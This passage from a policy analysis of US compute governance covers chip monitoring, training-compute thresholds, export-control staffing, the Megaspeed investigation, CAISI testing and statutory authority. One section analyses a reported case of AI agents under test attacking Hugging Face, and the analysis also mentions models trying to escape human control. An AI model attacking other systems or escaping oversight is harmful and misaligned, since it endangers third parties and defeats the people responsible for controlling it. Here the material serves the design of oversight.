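The most ambitious proposal would seal every AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors each instruction and data transfer. The second processor could prove that the chip has obeyed an agreed rule without revealing the model or its data, and could block work that would break the rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this basic arrangement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the first of three reports on the idea written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

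Possible rules include limits on the total operations in a training run and on the size of the dataset, and a requirement for a valid licence. In principle, the same box could therefore serve the same purposes as Shavit's logs and an operating licence. It could also count how many operations went into one particular model, which power meters cannot measure.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the system into new chips, attaching it to existing ones, or approximating it with changes to firmware and software. They also consider using the component that connects a chip to the network as the point of control. This makes sense because a chip that can't exchange data with thousands of others is of little use for frontier training.

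The guarantees are the least mature of these tools. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called them "conceptual hardware modules" and recommended pursuing simpler measures, such as offline licensing, at the same time. A more modest version, which guaranteed only that the chip's readings were genuine, might be useful sooner. Rahman and Tajdari's software needs only that guarantee, and Gargiulo and Kulp recommend research on readings that a chip could sign and an operator could not alter. Signing nine measurements a second would be much easier for a processor than interpreting and evaluating everything the chip did.

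Even with these devices, officials would have to decide which rule to enforce. They could program a limit of 10^26 operations into every chip in the country, but the limit would be useful only if that number still separated the models that needed scrutiny from those that didn't.

### Compute as a sign of capability

In 2023, Shavit wrote that total training compute had proved an indicator of a model's capabilities, but warned that researchers could not reliably predict particular abilities from it. Since then, several ways of improving models have weakened the link between training compute and capabilities.

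One is progress in efficiency. The Asterisk essay estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, originally cost between $4 million and $12 million and would have cost less than $1 million by 2023. Cheaper chips explain part of such a fall, and methods that need fewer operations can explain the rest. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that now requires 10^26 operations would require 10^25 in a little over three years. An unchanged threshold would then miss a model of that ability, and lowering the threshold to catch it would cover many more developers. Inspectors would also have to check more chips to catch the smaller run, 62 a month instead of six in the earlier example with 100,000 H100s.

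After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer can train it further by reinforcement learning, which means having it attempt tasks, such as fixing faulty programs, and adjusting it to favour the attempts that succeed. A rule that covers every stage of training counts this compute towards the total. But a single total treats all compute alike, and compute used for practising cyberattacks may add more danger than the same amount used for reading text. Shavit anticipated this problem and suggested rules that combined several measures. For instance, a developer that had used more than a set amount of compute to train a model in coding by reinforcement learning could be barred from letting the model exceed a certain score on a chosen test.

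Reinforcement learning could also be harder to recognise from outside. The model spends much of the time generating attempts, which is physically the same as inference, and the developer updates it in between. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three forms of training on every model, but not reinforcement learning. Kimpson's monitor detected training that alternated with inference, but reinforcement learning across thousands of chips may look quite different.

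Developers can also use more compute when they run a model, by letting it work through a problem for longer, having it try many answers and choose the best, or running many copies together. The same trained model might complete tasks it would fail with less compute at run time. Measures of training compute don't include this extra compute. Counting chips is more useful here, because a company needs a lot of hardware to run many copies at once, however it trained them. An operating licence that counted all operations would also include the compute used to run models.

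Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on examples produced by a larger one, is perhaps the hardest case for a compute threshold. The smaller model can acquire many of the larger model's skills with far less training compute. A rule could also count the operations the larger model used to produce the examples, but the total might still be well below the threshold. If one company made both models, the regulator would at least know whom to ask. If someone else collected the examples through a public chatbot, nothing about the chips would reveal the connection.

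A finished model also does not stay on the chips that trained it. Shavit points out that anyone who obtains the weights can copy them undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. The Asterisk essay considered whether someone could train a model without a large cluster by linking many ordinary computers. It estimated that training GPT-3 this way would take about a month on 10,000 laptops, which would cost $24 million in total, and called such a setup infeasible at the time.

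These are good reasons not to treat a compute threshold as a measure of danger, but the best argument for thresholds is that a regulator can use them to decide which developers to examine first. Compute is well suited to this because a company has to plan for it before training begins. The developer of a very large model will have reserved the chips before there is a model to test. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so the regulator can question all of them and leave everyone else alone.

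Falling costs also weaken this argument less than they seem to. Shavit thought the largest training runs were likely to produce the models with new abilities, which are the ones society most needs time to prepare for. If that remains true, a regulator that examines the leading developers will learn about a dangerous ability before smaller companies can reproduce it cheaply. The regulator can't stop all of them from reproducing it, but it can warn hospitals, software makers or the police. The argument would fail if a new method let a small developer reach a dangerous ability first. To notice that, a regulator would need other sources of information, such as tests of published models and reports from researchers.

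Much of the remaining difficulty comes from applying the threshold to individual models rather than to companies. If any company that trained one model above 10^26 operations had to answer for all the models it developed afterwards, its distilled models and later reinforcement learning would be covered, whatever compute they used. The threshold would also need regular revision, as both the 2023 order's figure and the Diffusion Rule's floating limit illustrate. A compute threshold used this way is a reasonable first filter but not a sufficient one, because a company below it may still have built something dangerous.

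### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident gives a better idea of what the tools would contribute. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools on its own to carry out tasks. OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, both published reports on the attack in August.

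Suppose every tool had been in force at the data centres where the agents ran, and the test involved running models but not training them.

| Tool | What officials would have learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | The customer was OpenAI, if it rented the chips | When OpenAI opened the account |
| Cluster licence | The site held a large number of chips and met security standards | On application and at each regular report |
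| Location signal | The registered chips were where they should have been | At each check |
| Power or telemetry monitor | The chips were running models | Within seconds or minutes |
| Operating licence | The chips had permission to run | At each renewal |
| Training log | Which models were on the inspected chips, and how OpenAI had trained them | At the next inspection |

Each of these results would have looked normal. OpenAI is a well-known customer entitled to use its chips, and testing a model is an ordinary use of them. The power monitor would have been the fastest tool, but an agent attacking another company and an agent writing a report both count as inference. A monitor that compared the current with OpenAI's declaration would have shown that the declaration was accurate.

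The training log comes closest to being useful. Shavit suggested that chips could save fingerprints during inference as well as training, so investigators might have been able to confirm after the attack which models took part. The log could have helped before the attack only if officials had read the training transcripts before the test. If a transcript had shown extensive practice at hacking, they could have asked how OpenAI planned to contain the agents. They would have needed a rule that gave them the transcript at that stage, and staff who could understand it.

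Once officials knew about the attack, a regulator might have used operating licences to disable the chips if OpenAI had been unable or unwilling to stop the agents, provided that the licences allowed immediate cancellation. Monthly licence checks would have been far too slow. Officials would also have had to know which chips to disable, and an accurate registry would have saved time in identifying them.

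To notice the attack, someone had to see what the agents were doing outside their test. The obvious places to look are the developer's records of the agents' actions, the developer's outgoing network traffic and the victim's security logs. None of the export-control tools collects these. The closest thing to an incident-reporting duty in BIS's rules was the requirement that validated end users report stolen or missing chips within 30 days. A domestic rule aimed at incidents like this one would have to require reports on how models behave, within hours or days.

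## The export-control agency as a domestic overseer

BIS's export rules don't cover how an AI model behaves, but in October 2023 President Biden ordered BIS to ask American developers about it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Whether BIS could do this work now depends on its staff, its independence from the companies and the White House, and its freedom to share what it learns.

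### The federal reporting scheme

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop powerful general-purpose models had to describe their training, security and test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Commerce gave the work to BIS, which already surveyed industries that supply the armed forces. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law for keeping industry ready for national defence, though lawyers dispute whether it authorizes these reporting requirements.

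On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It later confirmed that it had collected information in response to the order. The public did not learn the answers, because the DPA forbids officials to disclose such answers unless the President decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defence.

BIS then proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. Under its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register (2024), a company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

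- training a model with more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or developing a cluster with a theoretical speed of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, without sparsity, and with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The order had set the networking threshold at 100 gigabits per second. BIS's higher figure would exclude clusters whose links are too slow for the largest training runs. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, for which the order had set a threshold of only 10^23 operations.

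BIS didn't specify the bit length of these operations, so a company that trained at 8 bits could arguably reach the speed threshold with 50,000 H100s instead of 100,000. A threshold in TPP would have avoided the ambiguity.

A developer that planned a large training run for August would have notified BIS by 15 April. BIS would have replied with questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them. It would then have had 14 days to supply any missing answers and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. If it had no further large projects, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

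The questions would have covered at least four subjects:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response;
- any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

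BIS was particularly interested in whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, or copy itself.

On paper, these reporting requirements covered nearly everything a domestic overseer needs to know. The cluster reports would have shown who held the largest amounts of compute and where it was, including developers such as Google and xAI that own their chips. The other answers would have covered training, capabilities and safeguards. BIS would also have learned of large training runs before they began.

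Compliance would also have taken little time. BIS expected the thresholds to apply to between zero and 15 companies, all of them wealthy, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Shared among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

The proposal's main weakness was that BIS would have depended on the companies' own answers. The DPA allows officials to inspect premises and records, but the proposal set out no routine for doing so. It also did not require developers to test their models, and it gave BIS no power to delay a training run. BIS justified the questions by the defence industry's needs, such as knowing whether a model was reliable enough to use in military equipment. It did not explain what it would do if a developer reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen.

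BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds. BIS had partly anticipated the objection by promising to update the thresholds as technology changed. It had also defined training broadly enough to include later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a developer couldn't stay below 10^26 by counting only the first stage.

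The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. BIS had carried out its survey of frontier developers, but the quarterly reports never began, so it has no experience of tracking developers' answers from one quarter to the next.

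### Staff, money and inspections

Most of BIS's staff either process export licences or investigate violations. *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of them vacant. Its funding had roughly doubled since 2013, but more than half of the 182 positions it gained in that time went to a new office that protects American communications technology from foreign adversaries.

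The licensing side had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. The number of licence applications it processed each year rose from about 24,800 in 2013 to 37,900 in 2023, or from about 114 per position to 174.

Enforcement has grown faster, especially in the past year. Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, gave Congress the latest figures in July (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). The earlier figures below come from GAO, Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026), the testimony of BIS's head of export enforcement.

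| BIS enforcement | Earlier | 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $87 million (fiscal 2025) | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 247 (fiscal 2024) | 299 | 669 |
| Officers abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

The figures in the final column may prove optimistic. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested a 123% increase in enforcement funding, but the actual increase was about 40%, from $87 million to $122 million. The administration requested $303 million for BIS as a whole, and Congress provided $235 million, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law.

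Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was asking for money, so he had reason to stress the shortage, but GAO's figures also suggest one. GAO also criticised BIS's planning. BIS had last assessed its long-term staffing needs in 2016 and could not show GAO how it arrived at the number of positions it requested each year. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

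BIS checks buyers in person mainly through end-use checks, which are visits to foreign customers before it approves a licence or after the goods arrive. It carried out 1,509 in 2023, across all the products it controls, from firearms to chips. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general reported that BIS hadn't documented its process for these checks and that its staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable result (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). The audit concerned controls on Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023, so BIS may have improved since. A domestic inspection programme would need staff to follow up reliably when, for example, an inspector found undeclared chips in Texas.

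Staff numbers are probably not the main obstacle to domestic oversight. Fifteen developers are few compared with 37,900 licence applications, and a unit of several dozen people could visit every frontier data centre in the country. BIS also built its communications technology office quickly, with 104 positions in fiscal 2023. That office already deals with products used inside the United States, and in January 2025 it issued a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Kessler requested no extra money for the office and expects it to remain busy with the car rule for now, though he said BIS would later consider rules for other sectors with supply-chain risks.

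Finding people with the right skills would be harder. BIS employs special agents who investigate smuggling, analysts who trace shell companies, and engineers who judge whether a product needs a licence. Kessler's request includes $11.7 million for 38 more positions for engineers and technical experts to support enforcement and licensing. These people could count chips, examine a cluster's network and notice false paperwork, but judging whether a developer rigorously tested a model's cyberattack skills takes different expertise.

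BIS has shown that it can punish large companies. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and this year it reached a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. But the maximum civil penalty under ECRA is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. If a developer left a dangerous test result out of a report, there would be no transaction to value, and the maximum would be about $374,000. That is trivial for a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, so a domestic scheme would need its own penalties.

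### Megaspeed

BIS's investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, tested both its ability to count chips and its independence from a powerful American company. Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming and cloud company. In the year after June 2024, it bought roughly $2 billion of Nvidia's best chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS started investigating in 2024, and that September American officials visited a site run by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and found some of the chips still in their boxes, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, which relays New York Times reporting. The officials suspected that the chips might be headed to China but had no firm proof.

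Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's hardware and told the government that it was where it should be. But Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case* reports that Bloomberg's analysis of trade records indicated the inventory calculations had missed 50,000 chips, which Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more warehouses containing the missing hardware but wouldn't disclose how many chips it had found there.

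A domestic registry that relied on the chipmaker's sales records could miscount chips, because American developers also buy them inside servers made by other companies. A count that missed 50,000 chips would be off by half a frontier training cluster, even if nobody had broken the law. Officials would need delivery records from both Nvidia and the server makers, and would have to match the serial numbers.

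In late summer 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Kessler to ask whether BIS had been involved when Singapore's police detained a Megaspeed executive. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that in the following weeks BIS staff had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, a rule BIS applied to no other company. Staff were also told not to mention Megaspeed in external communications. Teter contacted investigators directly and asked one for a meeting, but the investigator declined. Late that year the Justice Department asked BIS to pause its work on the investigation. The same people say BIS had enough evidence to act but has made no progress since.

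BIS replied that it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book", and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Boston 25 News' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation who denied that Nvidia had intervened. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that Kessler also told the investigators to continue by the book, and that there is no evidence he ordered them to share information or change their findings. BIS routinely works with the Justice Department on criminal cases, and prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand aside, so the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia's calls caused the handover. Megaspeed denies any illegal transfers and says that American and Malaysian inspections found no violations.

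BIS could still have restricted Megaspeed's purchases while prosecutors worked. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that his department, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had for months supported adding Megaspeed to it. "Commerce has the pen," he said. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies ten days later, after weeks of news reports about an affair between Megaspeed's former executive and Nvidia's chief executive.

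The best-supported criticism is that BIS acted late. The reported limits on contact with Nvidia rest on anonymous sources, but they would matter more for domestic oversight than the delay. A special approval rule for one company might have an innocent purpose, such as keeping the handling of a sensitive case consistent. But every company under domestic oversight would be about as prominent as Nvidia, and many of their executives already deal directly with cabinet secretaries and the President. Investigators would therefore need the right to question a developer without a political appointee's approval.

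### Chip licences for China and the authorship of the remote-access rule

The H200 licences raise the same issue in BIS's licensing work. In December 2025 Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, until then barred from China, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% fee. From December to May, companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

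BIS granted these approvals through only 21 applications, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), so each covered about 42,000 chips on average. With so few applications, BIS could have investigated every buyer closely. Yet Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the committee, says that two companies named in Nvidia's applications are fronts for smugglers, and New York Times reporters found empty offices at both addresses. Mast did not establish that BIS had approved sales through either company. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* quotes an interview in which Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious security review.

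Commerce replied that its licensing follows a January 2026 rule, which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review and added significant security requirements. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none of the chips had arrived by May, and that Kessler told the committee in July that very few had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped the shipments. BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested.

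The records are therefore weak evidence that BIS is careless and better evidence that it follows the President's policy. Such deference is normal for a bureau headed by political appointees and usually desirable in foreign policy. But it would be a problem in a safety regulator if the President could relax a condition on a developer as part of a commercial deal.

The remote-access rule suggests that BIS doesn't always control its own regulations either. WilmerHale reports that BIS's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and it reads the wording as a sign of a split within the government. BIS had long advised companies that the export rules did not cover renting out computing power. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress had not passed. BIS may have doubted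 its legal power to write the rule, or its leaders may have opposed the policy. In either case, the wording shows that other departments can take over when the White House wants a rule that BIS has not produced, not that BIS's staff lacked the skill to draft it.

A President who wanted strict checks on AI developers could impose them quickly through BIS, as Biden did with the survey, but the next President could end them just as quickly, as Trump did. A developer that expected the rules to disappear would have little reason to invest in complying with them.

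### Who may see BIS's records

Even a well-staffed BIS would need to share some information with people who can test AI models. The files it holds now are subject to ECRA's confidentiality clause, which protects information from licence applications, required reports and investigations. The clause bars public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest. It allows access for particular purposes:

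- Agencies that enforce export controls exchange licensing information with BIS where enforcement requires it.
- The Departments of Defense, Energy and State see licence applications because they help to review them.
- Committees of Congress with jurisdiction over export controls can request the files, and so can GAO.

A committee may publish confidential information only if it determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest. The Foreign Affairs Committee used this power to publish the H200 records and called the release the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

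None of these purposes is the safety of American AI models. The clause mainly restricts public disclosure, so BIS might be able to share a file with another part of the government for a different purpose. But a cautious lawyer would want explicit permission, particularly if the file contained a company's expansion plans. Congress could grant that permission in one sentence naming the agency that may receive the information and how it may use it.

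A legal right of access would not be enough, as the reviewing departments have found. GAO reports that BIS keeps relevant information in several classified and unclassified systems. Energy Department officials did not always know when BIS had written a background report on a foreign buyer, because BIS stored these reports on a separate classified website that few of the officials could open. Officials sometimes recommended denying a licence just to start the formal dispute process, which would require BIS to show them more information.

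BIS also removed licence conditions that the other departments had agreed to. Defense officials identified seven such licences, and learned of the removals only while looking for precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of them, saying that some repeated promises the exporter had already made and others did not apply to the transaction. That may well be right, but BIS should have told the other departments beforehand. If BIS ran a domestic cluster licence and a testing agency proposed safety conditions, the agency would need assurance that BIS could not drop them without telling it.

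If BIS again used the DPA to collect information about a company's domestic operations, a different confidentiality clause would apply. The 2024 proposal would have protected developers' answers under that act, whose test for disclosure is national defence. BIS could then hold records of a developer's foreign chip shipments under one law and its training plans under another, and a testing agency would need access to both to compare them.

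For now, the restrictions on sharing BIS's licence files barely hinder domestic oversight, because the files contain so little about chips in the United States. The restrictions would become important once BIS had a domestic registry or a new round of training reports to share.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Commerce Department also has a group that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, Commerce's measurement and standards agency, and began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities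 that might threaten national security, including those related to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

BIS and CAISI therefore have almost opposite strengths. BIS has agents who can investigate companies and lawyers who know how to impose penalties, but its staff are trained to judge products and buyers. CAISI's researchers can measure what a model does, but under its 2025 mandate they depend on developers for access. A developer that disliked the results could decline the next test. CAISI might also be unaware of a model its developer had not mentioned, whereas BIS would learn that such a model was coming if developers had to report large training runs.

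Lutnick said in his announcement that CAISI would coordinate with other parts of Commerce, including BIS. That general promise leaves open which files CAISI may see, when it will see them and what happens after a worrying test, and GAO's findings suggest that these details matter. It helps that CAISI and BIS report to the same secretary, who could assign staff to a joint team without asking another department, but that would also leave both exposed to the same political pressure. Congress is investigating Lutnick's handling of Megaspeed and the H200 licences, and he has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

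A sensible division would have BIS handle chips, identities and penalties, and CAISI handle questions about models. Suppose a developer told BIS in April that it would begin a large training run in August. BIS could compare the plan with the chips registered at the site and ask the developer about any difference. CAISI could use the notice to prepare tests and arrange with the developer when CAISI would get access to early versions of the model. If the developer later refused access, BIS could apply whatever penalty Congress had provided.

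The quarterly timetable that BIS proposed in 2024 would have suited this arrangement well for planned training runs but badly for incidents. Each notification covered the next six months and the following one was due after three, so a developer that planned ahead would have given three to six months' notice of a new training run. But if a developer's agent attacked another company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face this July, the developer might not have told BIS for up to three months. CAISI would need to hear within hours, while the developer still had the agent's records and could rerun the same model under observation.

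## Which statutes reach chips that never leave the country

A joint team from BIS and CAISI would need a law that let it demand answers from developers. The export statutes give BIS strong powers over chips that cross a border, but only narrow ones over conduct inside the United States. A few other laws come closer to covering a developer's domestic work.

### Sales inside the United States

In the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter, which contains ECRA, Congress defined the three transactions at the centre of BIS's authority:

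- An **export** includes sending an item out of the United States, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it.
- A **reexport** includes sending an item from one foreign country to another, and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States.
- An **in-country transfer** means a change in an item's end use or end user "within the same foreign country".

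Suppose a server maker in Texas sells 10,000 chips to xAI for its cluster in Memphis. The sale is not an export, because the chips stay in the United States, and it is not a reexport, because they don't start in a foreign country. The chips do have a new end user, but an in-country transfer has to happen within a foreign country, so the sale isn't one. If xAI later switches the chips from serving customers to training a model, their end use changes, but that isn't an in-country transfer either, because the chips are still in the United States.

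These definitions leave little room to cover deliveries within the United States. Two of them say "includes", which usually means that the list is not complete, but no ordinary meaning of "export" covers a delivery from Texas to Tennessee. The definition of in-country transfer would fit best, but it says "means", so it is complete.

The EAR describe every item in the United States as "subject to the EAR", so BIS has jurisdiction over a chip before anyone tries to ship it. But the owner needs a licence only for the transactions and activities that the rules control.

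Chinese ownership of the buyer doesn't necessarily change the result. ECRA's definition of a foreign person excludes companies incorporated in the United States, so a Chinese company's Delaware subsidiary could generally buy chips for a site in Virginia without an export taking place. The remote-access rule also doesn't reach computing power rented from an American site because, as National Law Review points out, it relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer and refers to the "foreign data center".

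### Foreign employees

Export law applies inside a developer's offices if the developer employs foreigners. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which the EAR treat as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The release can be through a document, a conversation or a look at a screen. Companies that sponsor engineers for H-1B work visas must already state on the petition whether they need an export licence to share technology with the engineer.

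Deemed-export rules cover knowledge, not hardware, so letting a Chinese citizen run a program on an H100 in Texas does not count as exporting the chip. BIS has also exempted deemed exports from its main licence requirements for advanced chips.

To use deemed exports for oversight, BIS would have to put model weights or training code on its control list, as it did with weights in the Diffusion Rule. A developer would then need a licence for each foreign researcher who could see them. BIS could ask what the project was, who had access and how the company protected the weights, and it could attach conditions to the licence. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so BIS would probably learn of most frontier projects at first.

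But a developer could avoid the licence requirement by restricting a project to citizens and permanent residents, who are not foreign persons under ECRA. If BIS refused a licence, the foreign researcher would have to leave the project, but the training run could go ahead. The requirement also depends on who sees the model, whereas an overseer wants to know what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen, and that risk does not depend on whether Americans trained it.

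### Activities of US persons

ECRA also allows controls on "specific activities of United States persons, wherever located". "United States persons" includes anyone in the United States, and the controls can apply even if no item crosses a border. But the statute lists the activities, which concern nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain related plants and projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services.

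BIS has already applied this power to AI. In May 2025 guidance, it warned that a US person might need a licence to support training a model for a China-based company if they knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The requirement could cover a cloud provider in Virginia that the remote-access rule leaves out.

A regulator would probably struggle to show that a developer is taking part in an activity relating to biological weapons just because its model can explain how to make a pathogen. The statute refers to specific weapons activities, and selling a general-purpose model to millions of people is hard to describe as one. The argument has some basis in the EAR, which define "support" to include services that a person knows may assist a prohibited use, but it would also cover the publisher of a microbiology textbook.

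The argument would also give developers a reason to test less, because it depends on what a developer knows, and developers learn about their models' dangerous abilities by testing for them. The EAR's definition of knowledge covers deliberate ignorance, which helps a little, but a company that tested thoroughly would still take on more legal risk than one that tested just enough to appear responsible.

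### Domestic sales and licence conditions

A domestic sale can violate the EAR if the seller knows that the chips are going abroad illegally. General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from selling, storing, financing or servicing an item that they know has been or is about to be exported illegally. A reseller in Texas who expects the buyer to send servers to China illegally can therefore be liable without exporting anything.

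BIS could build on this by publishing a list of warning signs for bulk chip sales inside the country, such as a newly formed buyer with no data centre. Cautious resellers would then ask their larger customers where the chips were going and keep the answers. Those records would help investigators trace smuggled chips, but an overseer would learn almost nothing from them about a developer that installs its chips where it promised, because no one suspects such a developer, like OpenAI in Abilene, of smuggling them to China.

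Licence conditions offer more scope, because a company that wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to approve its exports may have to accept duties at home in return. Companies seeking validated end-user status under the Diffusion Rule would have had to do so. BIS already takes account of the domestic market in export licensing. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for the H200 sales to China, includes conditions on the supply of chips to American customers.

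BIS could therefore require licences for sending model weights abroad and grant them only after CAISI has tested the model. This is probably the best way to obtain domestic safety tests under the existing export statute. Under ECRA, the government should use export controls only to the extent necessary for certain national security and foreign policy purposes, including preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons would fit that purpose well, but testing whether it tries to escape human control would be harder to justify.

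A developer could avoid the condition by keeping its weights in the United States and serving foreign customers from there. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has historically not treated this kind of access as an export, as long as users can't download the software and receive no code or controlled technology. The condition would also come too late to prevent some accidents, because a company doesn't need an export licence to test a model in its own building. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test.

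### The dispute over remote access

The remote-access rule shows how broadly BIS is now willing to read ECRA. According to Wiley, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and repeated this in 2014. BIS reasoned, in a passage WilmerHale quotes, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to what BIS can control under ECRA. The House has passed a version of the bill, but the Senate has not.

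The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls", and ECRA gives it a good argument for saying so. BIS can require a licence for a chip export because of how the buyer will use the chip, and it has done so for years. After delivery, ECRA treats a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the chip doesn't move. If a data centre in Finland begins renting its chips to a Chinese company, BIS can say that the chips have a new end user. ECRA also lets BIS take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, as long as no other law prohibits it.

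Critics can answer that the data centre is still the end user and its end use is still renting out computing power, so BIS is regulating a service. Jones Day describes the rule as requiring licences "based on services provided through the use of items", and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) distinguishes the rule's controls on exporting chips from its restrictions on using them once they are abroad. WilmerHale notes that many of those providing the service are not US persons. BIS's support for the bill also suggests that it thought the statute had a gap. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress failed to pass, since bills fail for many reasons. However, the Supreme Court has mentioned such bills when an agency claimed a large new power.

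BIS's weakest claim is that a control from October 2023 already required a licence when a restricted company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. WilmerHale reports that BIS wants companies that violated this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable", and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access.

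Even supporters of the rule make BIS's position awkward. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chairman John Moolenaar praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. If there was a loophole, the companies that used it were presumably obeying the law. A company facing a penalty for its conduct in 2024 could also show a judge BIS's written advice.

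The requirements for future exports are more likely to survive a legal challenge, because they apply to the shipment of a chip, which ECRA plainly covers. The duty on data centres that already have their chips is more doubtful. But BIS may not need a court to enforce that duty. Under the rule, operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions", and BIS controls access to the next generation of chips, which most operators will want even if they doubt the rule is legal.

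This may also explain why no one appears to have sued by early December. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and companies that object to the rule have reason to comment before suing.

A complete victory for BIS would do little for domestic oversight. Its best argument depends on a change of end use in a foreign country, so it does not apply inside the United States. BIS could go further and declare that any foreigner who uses an American chip over the internet receives an export. That would bring the foreign customers of American cloud companies under the EAR, but not an American developer training a model in Texas.

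### The Defense Production Act

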